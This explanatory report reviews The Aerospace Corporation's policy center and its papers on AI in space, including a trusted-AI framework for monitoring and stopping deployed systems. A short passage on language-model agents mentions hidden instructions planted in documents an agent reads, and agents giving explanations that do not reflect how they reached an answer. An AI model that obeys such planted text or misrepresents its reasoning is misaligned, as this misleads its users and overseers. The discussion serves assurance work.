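# The Center for Space Policy and Strategy on Artificial Intelligence in National Security Space

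## The Center, its sponsors and its papers on AI

The Center for Space Policy and Strategy ("the Center") is the policy research group of The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that advises the US government on space systems. The company, usually called Aerospace, works mainly on national security space, meaning the satellites, ground systems and operations that the US military and intelligence agencies use. Since 2018 the Center has published at least four papers related to artificial intelligence (AI), covering brain-inspired computer chips, satellite imagery, trust in AI systems, and the uses of AI across space missions. AI is a side interest for the Center. Its *Research Areas* page lists seven fields, from national security to climate, and has no separate heading for AI.

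Aerospace's 2026 documents give its address as Chantilly, Virginia, and it also has a major site in El Segundo, California. It had about 4,000 employees in 2019, according to the Center's brochure *Independent Insight from a Trusted Technical Advisor*, and more than 4,800 by 2026, according to the company's *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026), a summary of its AI strategy. It operates a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a private body that does long-term research and technical work for a government sponsor. In slides for an *AFCEA Luncheon*, Aerospace vice president Nygren (2026) described it as the only FFRDC dedicated to space.

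### What an FFRDC may do, and who pays

The rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most US government purchasing. Under its section on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term need that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively. To do that, its staff have more access than a normal contractor would to data from the government and its suppliers, including sensitive and proprietary material.

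In return for this access, an FFRDC must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. The government does not intend it to use its privileged information to compete with private firms. It may work for customers other than its sponsor only where the private sector does not otherwise offer the work. These limits make commercial as well as legal sense, because a satellite builder has less to fear from showing its designs to Aerospace's engineers if Aerospace will not bid against it.

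The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2001) limits a sponsoring agreement to five years, but the sponsor can renew it after a review. These arrangements look durable, because when officials rewrote the purchasing rules in 2025, they kept a subpart for FFRDCs in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), with headings on sponsorship, use, review and termination. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the wider rewrite had moved into formal rulemaking, with public comment, by July 2026.

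Aerospace's core contract is with Space Systems Command, the buying arm of the US Space Force. The ten-year contract dates from October 2018 and has a ceiling of about $19.3 billion, according to the contract-data site HigherGov. The site lists it as sole source because the government believes no other supplier has the same capabilities. For fiscal 2025 the command exercised an option worth about $1.25 billion, which brought the contract's cumulative face value to about $8.19 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award* notice. That averages roughly $1.17 billion a year over seven fiscal years.

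Aerospace also works with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, according to *The Aerospace Corporation*, a profile The Washington Times took from Wikipedia. It also sells services to civil agencies, and in June 2026 The Aerospace Corporation (2026) announced a $15 million contract to support mission operations for Landsat, the government's long-running series of Earth-imaging satellites. These contract records don't list the Center's budget separately, so they don't show who paid for any particular paper.

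### The Center inside the company

The Center is part of Aerospace, not a separate corporation. Its executive director, Jamie Morin, is also the company's vice president for Defense Strategic Space. In that role he leads technical support to the most senior levels of the Department of Defense, including Space Force headquarters, according to the Center's *Jamie Morin* page. Before joining Aerospace, he ran the Pentagon office that evaluates the department's plans, programs and budgets.

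A senior advisory council advises on the research agenda and reviews individual projects. Five of the council's seven members were retired military officers when it was announced in SpaceNews. Steve Isakowitz, then Aerospace's chief executive, said in the announcement that the council strengthened the Center as "a critical resource to our customers and the entire space community".

On its *About* page, the Center calls its research nonpartisan and says it "does not advocate for particular policies". It offers analysis and data to decisionmakers and to the public debate. Its authors do tell policymakers what they ought to look into and avoid, so the line between analysis and advocacy is soft in practice. "Nonpartisan" is also narrower than "independent", since authors can favor neither political party and still have reasons not to embarrass the Space Force.

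The authors gain mostly technical expertise from this position. The most recent of the AI papers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025), has five authors, only two of whom work in the Center. Of the other three, Lauren Perry builds AI into software programs for intelligence, defense and commercial customers, and Erik Linstead and Andrew Brethorst belong to Aerospace's data science and AI department. Few policy institutes could staff a paper that way. The privileged access is harder to detect in the paper. Its 52 notes cite news stories, NASA pages, conference papers and other public material, so an outsider could have assembled the same evidence, though perhaps not judged it as well.

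The other advantage is that Aerospace has no satellites or AI models to sell to the officials who read the Center's papers. This advantage was always a matter of degree, and Aerospace's own work on AI now qualifies it further. In April 2026 the company announced that it had built a proof-of-concept AI tool with Google's public-sector business, for engineers who run large constellations of small satellites (press release, *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution*). Its chief executive, Tanya Pemberton, told SpaceNews in a *Q&A* (2026) that it is also training AI models, drawing on more than 65 years of test data, to inform spacecraft design and speed up the diagnosis of faults. In its strategy document, the company calls for widespread adoption of AI in virtually every part of the space sector. Aerospace may not be a vendor in the usual sense,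 but it has a stake in what the Center concludes about how useful AI is.

The Center's papers are probably cautious about criticizing sponsors. Their readers include the officials who renew Aerospace's agreement and fund its work, so an author who found that a sponsor had bought AI badly would be criticizing a customer. This incentive does not show that any sponsor has altered a paper, and there is some evidence against such caution. Frakes and colleagues warn against wasting public money on marketing hype and report that AI has had an uneven effect across space missions. Their paper is much less enthusiastic about AI than the company's own strategy.

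### The papers in order of date

- **November 2018.** Bersuker, Mason and Jones (2018), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, survey chips that imitate some functions of the brain and consider whether satellites could use them.
- **2019.** A paper on satellite imagery gives the name "GEOINT Singularity" to a future in which anyone can get real-time, AI-analyzed images of the Earth (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence), and prefers concealment to limits on imaging.
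- **2021.** Slingerland and Perry, in *A Framework for Developing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, break AI development into phases and set out practices meant to reduce the chance of harm.
- **November 2025.** Frakes and colleagues define the main AI terms for policymakers and review where space missions already use the technology.
- **March 2026.** Two authors of the 2025 brief, Paul Frakes and Katherine Melbourne, discuss it with Pamela Wood, an autonomy expert at Aerospace, in The Space Policy Show's episode *Applications of AI to Space*, part of the Center's podcast series.

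The 2018 paper is the most technical of these. It opened "Game Changer", a series the Center created to assess emerging technologies and the events that might bring them to market, according to SpaceRef's *CSPS Unveils a New Series of "Game Changer" Papers*.

Its argument starts from a limit of ordinary computers called the von Neumann bottleneck. The processor and the memory are separate, so moving data between them takes time and energy. A neuromorphic chip does its basic arithmetic, multiplying numbers and adding up the results, inside arrays of memory elements that already hold the data, and many of these arrays run in parallel. Some designs use memristors, circuit elements whose resistance depends on their past activity, much as a connection between brain cells strengthens or weakens with use.

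Such a chip is attractive for satellites because they have little power to spare and often a poor link to the ground. Bersuker and colleagues suggest that a satellite with one could detect changes in its own images without sending them all down for processing, adjust its behavior as new data arrived, or watch for a cyberattack while an enemy jammed its communications.

They acknowledged that this was far off and knew of no successful demonstration in space. Makers have to tailor the hardware to particular applications, which is profitable only in a large market, and the space market is small. They therefore expected the space sector to "spin in" designs from consumer electronics and research laboratories, after adapting them to survive radiation. Their leading commercial example, IBM's TrueNorth chip, had a million artificial neurons and more than 250 million programmable connections. However,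 it could not learn efficiently on the chip, and the processing required elsewhere could cancel out the power savings.

The paper's performance figures need care because it puts TrueNorth's computational efficiency at 340 times that of the graphics processors of the day, yet rates the chip's energy consumption as "high" in its comparison of suppliers. For Intel's Loihi chip, it gives only a claim of up to 1,000 times the efficiency of general-purpose computing. The paper is best read as an early market survey. Seven years later, Frakes and colleagues still described radiation-hardened electronics as short of computing power and did not mention neuromorphic chips.

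The Center does not appear to have followed the 2025 brief with another paper on AI. In June 2026 its *All Papers* list showed three newer titles, on the European Union, commercial procurement and space transportation. Among the 30 most recent titles, only the brief's named AI, and none was devoted to AI acquisition, the AI workforce or international norms for AI in space. An older page of the list has 30 more titles, none of them on AI. Titles may not reveal everything the Center has published on AI, since a broad collection such as the *Space Agenda 2025 Compendium* can discuss it inside a chapter.

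The parent company, Aerospace, fills some of the gap. In its strategy, it promises to embed AI throughout space acquisition, train an "AI-fluent workforce" and develop governance policies, but the document is a statement of corporate intent and gives each of these only a sentence or two. The Center and Aerospace have also covered newer AI topics in other formats. The Center's podcast, *The Space Policy Show*, has devoted an episode to data centers in orbit, and Aerospace's news site ran an item on the same subject, *Orbital Data Centers*, in May 2026.

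### Automation, autonomy and AI

Frakes and colleagues observe that people often use "AI" as a synonym for "autonomy" and confuse both with "automation". They distinguish the three because each has different design requirements.

Automation is one or more actions that a stimulus triggers according to a prewritten program, usually in an unchanging environment. Examples include a robotic arm that repeats the same motions on an assembly line and early weather satellites that broadcast their pictures without a command from the ground.

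Autonomy is a system's ability to operate with some independence from human control in a less predictable environment. In the brief's example, a robot must cross a room with obstacles to reach a target. It finds its way with a decision-making algorithm that also works in a similar room with different obstacles. The robot does not learn, however, so it may perform worse in circumstances its designers did not foresee. Autonomy comes in degrees, and designers can apply it to one subsystem, a whole spacecraft or an entire constellation.

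The authors use the US legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Their space example is a remote sensing satellite that cannot send everything it records to the ground at once. An onboard AI model trained on past data chooses what to send first. This satellite combines AI with autonomy, but a system can have either one without the other.

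The obstacle-avoiding robot has autonomy without AI. So do many large satellite constellations, which now assess collision risk and plan maneuvers on their own using conventional deterministic algorithms. One reason they don't use AI is a shortage of training data, because nobody knows which of the many thousands of recorded close approaches would have ended in a collision. AI without autonomy is just as common. An image-recognition model that has learned from data can search satellite pictures for signs of illegal logging and pass what it finds to an analyst, who decides what it means and whether to act.

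The line between AI and automation is less clear than the examples suggest. Frakes and colleagues count expert systems as AI, including those that run on hand-written if–then rules, which could also fairly be called automation. The legal definition is broad enough that the obstacle-avoiding robot, which makes decisions about a real environment, might also qualify as AI. In their examples, Frakes and colleagues seem to use a narrower test, whether the system has learned from data. That test is more useful to an engineer, since a learned system needs training data and a different kind of checking, but it is not the one in the statute they quote.

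A human-on-the-loop supervises an otherwise autonomous system and can step in, whereas a human *in* the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. On the downlink satellite, the model would set the order of transmission, and a human-on-the-loop could override it if, say, a commander needed one image urgently. According to Frakes and colleagues, the Space Force is already sorting the processes that suit AI from those where a human should always be on the loop. They leave open how long, and for which operations, that supervision will be necessary, and the Center's podcast notes call it a "cultural sticking point" in the adoption of AI.

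## The case for building trust into AI from the start

In *A Framework for Developing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, their 2021 paper for policymakers, Slingerland and Perry attribute reluctance to adopt AI largely to a lack of evidence. Officials considering an AI system want to know whether it will work as intended, how much testing is enough and how much risk they are taking on. Slingerland and Perry argue that developers should plan how to answer these questions before they train a model, and keep checking the answers for as long as the system is in use.

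The Center for Space Policy and Strategy defines trusted AI as a capability that gives reasonable confidence that it has met its users' objectives "in a proper and interpretable way over its lifetime". Reasonable confidence is less than a guarantee. Trust under this definition also depends on the task, so a system that can be trusted to sort images may not be trustworthy enough to steer a satellite.

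The paper condenses a framework that Aerospace first released in April 2020. The same authors wrote a fuller version for engineers, *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (2021). In it, they call trust a "suitcase word", AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word that people pack with many different ideas, and try to break it down into properties that engineers can measure.

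A program may encounter AI in one of three situations. In the first, only AI can meet a need, and the program must show that the system is fit to deploy. In the second, AI would improve something that already works, and officials must judge whether the gain justifies the extra investment. In the third, AI is already in operation, and the program must establish trust in it after the fact.

Slingerland and Perry give the example of a large constellation of small satellites in low orbit, where AI might reduce the work of building complex control software. This probably belongs to the second situation, since large constellations already use conventional algorithms to avoid collisions. Slingerland and Perry do not work through the example in detail, but it is a useful test of their method.

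### Specifying the task and the data

The framework has three parts, called threads. In the first, mission experts and AI developers together write an objective specification, which describes what the AI will do and how they will assess it. The specification needs to be precise because a model can satisfy its instructions without doing what anyone wanted. For example, a satellite told to collect as many images as possible neglects targets far from where it is already pointing, because its objective doesn't include each image's priority.

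For the constellation, developers would break a vague aim, such as keeping the fleet healthy and productive, into measurable tasks. They would also list known failure modes and states the system must never enter, such as a maneuver into a neighboring satellite's path. No one can train a model on every event it might encounter in orbit, so these prohibitions have to cover some of what training misses.

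The developers also write a data specification that records where the training data came from, how the sensors behaved, what changes with the seasons and how the data was cleaned. It separates routine inputs from exceptional ones. For example, a satellite's battery temperatures vary through the year with the time it spends in the Earth's shadow. A model trained on only a few months of data could mistake an ordinary seasonal change for a fault.

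The argument for starting early depends mostly on this thread, because the later checks compare the deployed system with what the developers recorded in it. If nobody has defined a routine input, a monitor cannot detect a departure from routine. For the same reason, the framework is weakest where AI is already deployed. A program that inherits a model without records of its training data must reconstruct them or do without, and the paper contains little advice on how.

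### Measuring the seven attributes

The second thread concerns the model's behavior. Slingerland and Perry list seven attributes of trust and suggest ways to assess them.

| Attribute | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The model performs consistently on routine inputs | An independent group reproduces the results; developers test the model in a replica of its operating environment |
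| Confidence | Stated confidence matches the observed error rate | Compare the two across the full range of inputs |
| Uncertainty | The system recognizes inputs outside its usual range | Add a separate technique that detects unfamiliar inputs |
| Adversarial robustness | Outputs stay consistent under attack, and the system detects the attack | Compare outputs on altered and unaltered inputs, and before and after someone poisons the training data |
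| Interpretability | Users can understand the cause of a prediction | Show which data influenced it, and find out whether the explanation helps users |
| Fairness | Outcomes are equitable across parts of the population or environment | Look for unbalanced data and uneven performance between subgroups |
| Familiarity | Users can anticipate the model's predictions | Run the model in "shadow mode", where its outputs affect no decisions, and compare them with users' expectations |

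Confidence and uncertainty are easy to confuse. An aircraft-recognition model trained on images of North American airports may have accurate confidence figures there, but it may give a wrong answer with high confidence when shown an aircraft from a manufacturer absent from its training data. The model needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Confidence is the easiest attribute to put into numbers. Suppose the constellation's AI issues 1,000 fault alerts, each at 90 percent confidence. About 100 of them should be wrong. If 300 are wrong, the system fails on confidence, because it is right only 70 percent of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference if the errors were independent, since the number of wrong alerts would then usually be between about 80 and 120.

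The engineers' version names a measure, expected calibration error, that extends this comparison to every level of confidence. Engineers sort predictions into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

Expected calibration error = Σ (predictions in group ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

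The illustration has only one group, so its calibration error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. A system with zero error could still perform poorly, because the measure excludes faults that never triggered an alert, and a model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 50 percent confidence.

Interpretability is harder to measure. The authors want explanations that make a prediction easier for the user to understand, which is a higher standard than just providing an explanation. One candidate measure in the engineers' version divides the agreement between user and algorithm by the time taken to label an input. Used alone, this measure would score an operator who quickly accepted a wrong answer as highly as one who quickly accepted a right one.

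Fairness here covers more than equal treatment of people. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a satellite behaves aggressively toward any nearby foreign object because its training data labeled all of them hostile. In the constellation, developers might check whether the AI diagnoses faults as accurately on the few older satellites as on the newer majority.

There are also practical ways to test or build the other attributes. A second team could test stability by trying to reproduce the fault-detection results from the same telemetry, the status data that satellites send down. Feeding the AI false telemetry would test its robustness. Controllers could build familiarity by having the AI draft plans for some months while they made the real decisions and recorded how often they had predicted its choices.

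### Monitoring and control after deployment

The third thread begins once the system is in use. Automated monitors check for forbidden states, unusual inputs, falling performance and signs of attack, using limits the developers set earlier. If the system falls outside those limits, the developers return to the first thread and update or replace the model.

Control means being able to interrupt or stop the AI with little effect on other systems. In one example from the paper, a simple rule-based program halts further maneuvers when a spacecraft approaches another. A constellation complicates this, because a satellite that suddenly stops following its plan may disrupt its neighbors' plans. The paper therefore sensibly calls for testing these controls across the whole system. Frakes and colleagues still left open in 2025 how much of the job a human supervisor should do.

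Slingerland and Perry ask policymakers to pair performance expectations with a way to verify them. Ideally, a program's requirements would refer to the attributes of trust and cover the monitors and safeguards as well as the model. For the constellation, officials might require a calibration test for fault alerts, a test with unfamiliar telemetry, and a demonstration of the handover to conventional software. They would also need to budget for this work, which a program focused on the model's accuracy could easily leave out.

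### The framework in use

Aerospace tried the framework on two projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which develops robotic spacecraft. *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial and summarizes interviews with JPL staff who build autonomous systems. Slingerland and Perry co-wrote the paper, so the trial was not an independent evaluation.

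The first project, Machine learning-based Analytics for Automated Rover Systems, was a set of algorithms meant to make a planetary rover safer and more productive. The second, the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, combined instruments and software to search for life on an icy moon. Its software would also summarize the observations and choose which data to send to Earth.

That choice is hard to check. According to Mandrake's *Model Interpretability as Key Trust Element for Onboard Science Autonomy*, a mission to a moon such as Europa may be able to send only 75 megabytes in total, including engineering data. Scientists on Earth would never see most of what the software left out, so they would have to trust its selection without the evidence they would normally use to judge it.

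*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial identified two more groups whose trust matters, the mission's science team and the wider scientific community. Even if engineers are satisfied with the software, other scientists still have to believe conclusions drawn from the data it selected. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (Amini, Ono and colleagues, 2022) tailored the threads to space exploration and added an estimate of the trust required, based on a mission's criticality and its main stakeholders. Both projects were still preparing software for future missions, so the trial improved the framework but did not test whether it prevents failures in flight.

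Another JPL project gives the general argument some support. In slides on the Perseverance Mars rover's onboard planner, JPL (2025) describes building trusted autonomy as a process that runs from conception to deployment. Engineers began work on the planner in 2016, started its test campaign in 2021 and put it into operation in October 2023. By December 2025, it had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). This is only one success, however, and adjusting a rover's schedule is a different problem from recognizing signs of life.

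In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Aerospace engineers Crombie and Byrne (2023) later tried a method on two AI systems that starts from the losses an organization wants to avoid and traces how people, software and procedures might cause them. They placed this kind of analysis in a "Thread 0", which comes before the first thread and identifies risks to the attributes of trust.

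Their main test case was an in-house tool that reads managers' weekly reports, picks out negative passages and looks for similar problems across Aerospace's customers. It passes matches with a similarity score of at least 65 percent to a person for review. Crombie and Byrne found more than 150 ways losses could arise and proposed over 100 remedies. Some of these causes had little to do with the model. For example, managers might leave bad news out of their reports, and even a model with excellent scores on all seven attributes would miss it.

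Aerospace also included the framework in its design process for a Pentagon-funded prototype in which people and AI work as a team. Tschan, O'Brien and Langford (2023), in *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA)*, show a coordinator comparing a person's reasons with the model's. In one example, the person identifies a dog as a collie, the model rates a Shetland sheepdog as more likely, and the coordinator checks which part of the picture influenced the model. They acknowledge that they simplified the prototype for demonstration.

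Aerospace also promoted the framework outside the space sector. In August 2021, it sent both versions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was gathering ideas for its AI Risk Management Framework (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The cover letter recommended the engineers' version as useful in any domain. Slingerland and Perry wrote more cautiously that no single framework could capture every aspect of trust for every application.

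NIST's final framework, published in January 2023, and Aerospace's both treat trust as a concern throughout a system's life and cover reliability, security, interpretability and fairness. NIST also lists privacy and accountability as characteristics of trustworthy AI, while Aerospace includes users' familiarity with the system. The similarities are poor evidence that one framework influenced the other, because by May 2021 Slingerland and Perry could already list eight comparable efforts from organizations including IBM, Microsoft, the Department of Defense and NIST itself.

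The framework remains prominent at The Aerospace Corporation, whose 2026 AI strategy names it as one of five main outcomes. The company also bases its mission assurance work for AI on the framework, meaning the engineering checks meant to give confidence that a space system will work as intended. It describes this work as "guaranteeing performance and reliability", a much stronger claim than the "reasonable confidence" of 2021, and nothing in the JPL trial justifies it. An undated company article, *Aerospace Drives AI Integration to Advance U.S. Leadership in Space*, still uses the future tense, stating that the framework "will provide guidance, resources and training".

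### How much trust is enough

The 2021 paper sets no minimum standards for its seven attributes, so a program could measure them all, get poor results and still claim to have followed the framework. In the calibration example, 300 wrong alerts are clearly too many, but the paper gives no basis for deciding whether 150 would be acceptable.

An error rate that is tolerable for sorting images could be disastrous for steering a satellite. Slingerland and Perry relate the trust required to the importance of the mission, the complexity of the algorithm and the system's autonomy. They draw these as the three sides of an "AI Risk Cube" but give no numerical values. Officials under pressure to deliver could therefore set the standard at whatever level the system had already reached. Crombie and Byrne suggest a partial remedy, which is not to finish tuning a model until it meets a required false-positive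 rate.

It is too early to set a pass mark for some attributes. The authors concede that research on many of the concepts continues and that some are too immature to deploy. The engineers' version illustrates all three threads with a cybersecurity tool for satellite ground systems, but Aerospace had not yet applied the framework to that tool. If a contract cites an attribute that nobody can test well, it may add more paperwork than assurance.

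The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels address the related problem of judging whether a system is ready for its next stage of development. A group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office developed them, and one of the authors works at Aerospace. Hobbs and colleagues use two nine-step scales, one for the maturity of the technology and one for people's trust in it. Comparing the two shows when people are overconfident in an immature system, or when operators may be neglecting a useful, mature one because they trust it too little.

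The trust scale starts with the designer, then moves to testers and operators, and ends when the whole community of operators accepts the system, including in conditions known to cause errors. The authors apply both scales to a hypothetical neural network that docks one satellite with another. The network starts in a simplified simulation and later practices in orbit with a simulated partner, so that it cannot hit anything. Two real satellites then approach each other in stages, with operators approving each one.

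The levels give a program manager a clearer sequence than the Trusted AI Framework does, though "acceptable" performance still has no numerical definition. The scales also need editing, because the level 7 software description repeats level 3's call for "early prototypes" even though level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point and ask for reports of both successful and problematic use.

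### Whether trust is the right word

Slingerland and Perry mention critics who think that AI can never be fully trusted, citing computer scientist Joanna Bryson's article "No One Should Trust AI", but they do not answer these critics. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, made a similar objection from inside the defense research community, arguing that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI.

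Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, keep the word "trust" but distinguish it from trustworthiness, which concerns the system. Trust is something people develop, and it depends on their relationship to the system and the context. On this view, most of the seven attributes measure trustworthiness, but familiarity is mainly about the user, and interpretability involves both the user and the system.

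The objection applies more to the framework's name than to its tests. Developers could drop the word "trust" and still check calibration, look for unfamiliar inputs and prepare a way to shut the system down. But the distinction matters when operators grow comfortable with a system for bad reasons. After months without incident, they may come to rely on a model that nobody has tested under emergency conditions.

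### Language-model agents

The attributes work best for a classifier, which takes one input and returns one answer that someone can later mark right or wrong. An agent built on a language model may take dozens of steps to finish a task, including reading documents and calling other software. Even if each step is 99 percent reliable and errors are independent, the agent will get a 20-step task entirely right only about 82 percent of the time. Good calibration on single answers is a poor guide to how the agent will do on the whole task.

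Other attributes need similar adjustment. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, which differs from altering a few pixels in an image. An agent can also produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The data specification may be the hardest, because a program that buys access to a commercial model will rarely know exactly what data the developer used to train it.

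The uncertainty attribute is still relevant. In Crescenta Valley Weekly's *AI at Work*, Mandrake argues that all AI systems, including chatbots, should be able to warn users when their answers are unreliable. Developers would have to test those warnings too, since a chatbot can express doubt about a correct answer and none about a wrong one.

The objective specification and the controls carry over more easily. A program can list actions that an agent must never take, limit its access to spacecraft commands and rehearse stopping it halfway through a task. The satellite-fault tool that The Aerospace Corporation built with Google would be a suitable test case, but its announcement did not mention the Trusted AI Framework.

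## The case for naming the technique before adopting it

Frakes and colleagues argue in their November 2025 brief that policymakers should specify which technique a program uses and which problem it addresses, instead of talking about "using AI" in general. Their other main claim is that US leadership in space depends more on how organizations adopt AI than on the technology itself.

The first claim rests on how much requirements differ among the methods called "AI." An expert system needs rules from a specialist. Supervised machine learning needs labeled examples, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabeled data. Reinforcement learning needs a measurable reward for the software to maximize. A large language model is expensive to train from scratch, but adapting an existing one to a program's own data takes a fraction of the computing power.

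One of the brief's examples is satellites' "patterns of life", their usual behavior, such as the small maneuvers that keep them in position. A supervised model can sort satellites into known types of behavior, but only after people have labeled many past cases. An unsupervised model can pick out an unusual satellite without labels, but an analyst then has to work out why it is unusual. An official offered "AI for tracking satellites" can't tell from that phrase which job the product does or what data it needs.

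Knowing the technique is less useful when the product is a general-purpose language model. The same model might draft a contract, summarize an intelligence report or write control software, and knowing its type doesn't help much in predicting how well it does any of them. The buyer learns more from the problem and from test results on it.

Frakes and colleagues also break their own rule in places. For example, they write that the Curiosity rover uses AI to navigate on Mars but do not name the technique.

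### Where space missions use AI

Remote sensing has adopted AI more widely than the other six areas the brief surveys, and NASA increasingly uses AI in astronomy and planetary exploration. These fields produce large amounts of complex data, which AI needs for training and is good at analyzing.

The clearest success is ExoMiner, a deep neural network that NASA trained to separate real planets around other stars from false signals. It validated 301 new planets from a catalogue of 100,000 candidate signals. In a 2025 demonstration, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and two companies had a satellite look ahead along its path, analyze the view and use the result to choose its next observations.

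AI is more of an aid in space domain awareness, the task of knowing and predicting what objects and actors in orbit are doing. It can help identify objects, schedule sensors and warn of space weather, but most of the work still relies on conventional algorithms. The sensor data are noisy, biased and inconsistent, and researchers are still working to produce good labeled examples.

For satellites that refuel or repair others, the main limit is the weak computing power of radiation-hardened electronics. Developers will probably have to train the software on the ground and refine it with flight data after launch.

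The evidence on security is the weakest. Frakes and colleagues conclude that threats in space will make AI necessary for better defenses, but the source they cite on AI-enhanced encryption is about cloud infrastructure. Their survey as a whole relies on examples, which show where people have found uses for AI but give much less evidence of how far it has improved the results.

### Why collisions are hard to learn from

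According to the brief, a lack of collision data is the main reason AI has generally not been used in space traffic management, the coordination that keeps satellites from hitting each other.

Some simple arithmetic shows how severe this shortage is. Suppose satellites make 10,000 close approaches, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and nobody maneuvers:

Expected collisions = 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

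There is also about a 37 percent chance of no collision, since (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. Collecting 100 examples of collisions would take about a million such approaches. A model that always predicted "no collision" would be right in 99.99 percent of cases but useless, because it would miss every collision.

Operators maneuver to avoid collisions. If they reduced the risk a hundredfold, the expected number of collisions would fall from 1 to 0.01. A successful maneuver also leaves a gap in the model's data, because nobody sees what would have happened had the satellite stayed on course. Satellites that cannot maneuver provide cleaner evidence, but very little of it. Two of them nearly collided in February 2024, according to the Center for Space Policy and Strategy's *Space Agenda 2025* (2024), and that incident adds one more miss to the data.

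Developers can simulate as many collisions as they want. They could take the estimated orbits of two satellites, generate thousands of possible positions from the known tracking errors, and count how often the satellites hit each other. A neural network trained on millions of these runs might estimate the risk faster than the simulator.

Simulation solves the shortage of examples, but the network would also learn the simulator's mistakes, such as understated tracking errors or missing unannounced maneuvers. The simulation can't show whether its examples are realistic, and real data would be slow to reveal the problem. In 10,000 approaches without maneuvers, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would produce one collision on average and a risk of 2 in 10,000 would produce two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

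The narrower task of predicting which collision warnings will fade looks more promising. New tracking data often change the estimated risk after a first warning, and a model could learn from past warnings how it is likely to change. The training data would not need to include any collisions, and the model might spare operators some unnecessary maneuvers. However, it would predict a later risk estimate, not whether a collision would occur.

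Other accounts give AI a larger role. *Preventing orbital crises with ethical AI*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes AI as "increasingly deployed" to monitor orbital traffic and predict collisions. An expert witness told Canadian parliamentarians that "a lot of the space traffic management is dependent on AI", according to openparliament.ca. Part of the disagreement may be about words. UNIDIR's example is a company that tracks objects with AI-powered radar, and conventional software could still decide whether a satellite should move. Some speakers may also be calling any automated maneuver AI, the confusion Frakes and colleagues want to clear up.

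Better predictions would not solve the coordination problem either. D'Amico explains in *Space Safety and Sustainability* that the US Space Force and others publish orbits for more than 36,000 objects larger than ten centimeters, but operators who receive a warning often have to arrange a response by email. In a 2024 conference paper, Newman describes NASA's four Starling satellites, which fly at the same altitude as SpaceX's Starlink constellation. Both groups maneuver automatically, so they would risk colliding if nobody screened their planned moves first.

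### How much depends on adoption

Frakes and colleagues' second claim is that researchers have found that how countries choose to adopt new technologies matters much more than the technologies themselves. They cite a 2018 article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, "Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power".

Horowitz supports a weaker version of this. He compares AI to enabling technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine, and argues that how organizations choose to use a technology generally shapes its impact. But he leaves open how much a technical lead in AI will be worth. If military AI comes mostly from commercial products, rivals may acquire it quickly and the first country to use it will gain little. If commercial AI proves hard to adapt for military use, the first countries to manage it could gain a larger advantage, and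 the technology itself would matter a great deal. He also writes about military power in general, so his article cannot settle the question for space.

The brief's survey gives mixed support for the second claim. Collision avoidance lacks data and satellites that service other spacecraft lack computing power, and more enthusiasm within an organization would not fix either problem by itself. In remote sensing, where good tools already exist, an agency's choices probably matter more. The claim is most convincing where the technology is mature enough for rivals to buy something similar.

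A year before the brief, AI was mostly background in the Center's introduction to *Space Agenda 2025*, a compendium of 16 chapters for the next administration. In the introduction, Kara Cunzeman wrote that the spread of AI had helped push technology companies to the top of the stock markets and that advances in it promised "new applications and efficiencies". AI appears in none of the chapter titles. The entry on space traffic, one of 20 priority issues, is about rules, norms and international coordination.

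### Buying AI

The brief in effect advises buyers to look past the label. Suppose a company offers the government "AI-powered collision avoidance". An official following this advice would ask whether the product had learned from data and, if so, where its examples of collisions came from. It would also make sense to ask whether the product outperforms the conventional algorithm it would replace. The company might answer that the product uses AI only to schedule the tracking sensors. The product could still be worth buying at the right price.

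Frakes and colleagues do not suggest contract terms or minimum test results. They leave how to test and verify AI systems to future research, although Slingerland and Perry's seven attributes of trust would have been an obvious place to start.

Space Systems Command, which holds Aerospace's core contract, sorts AI by user. Its data and AI officer, Bartley Stewart, describes three levels in the command's *The Guardian's Edge*. Everyone gets general-purpose tools, professions such as acquisition get specialized ones, and individual units get tools for a single problem, such as identifying the type of an incoming missile. An acquisition assistant would learn from the same purchasing rules as acquisition staff. These levels help decide who should have a tool but give little information about how it works or how to test it.

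Stewart also argues that much of AI's power lies in using it to develop an algorithm, "not necessarily using AI to do the thing". This approach could suit collision avoidance. If AI helped engineers write a better conventional algorithm, they would not need a history of collisions to train it and could check it much like other software.

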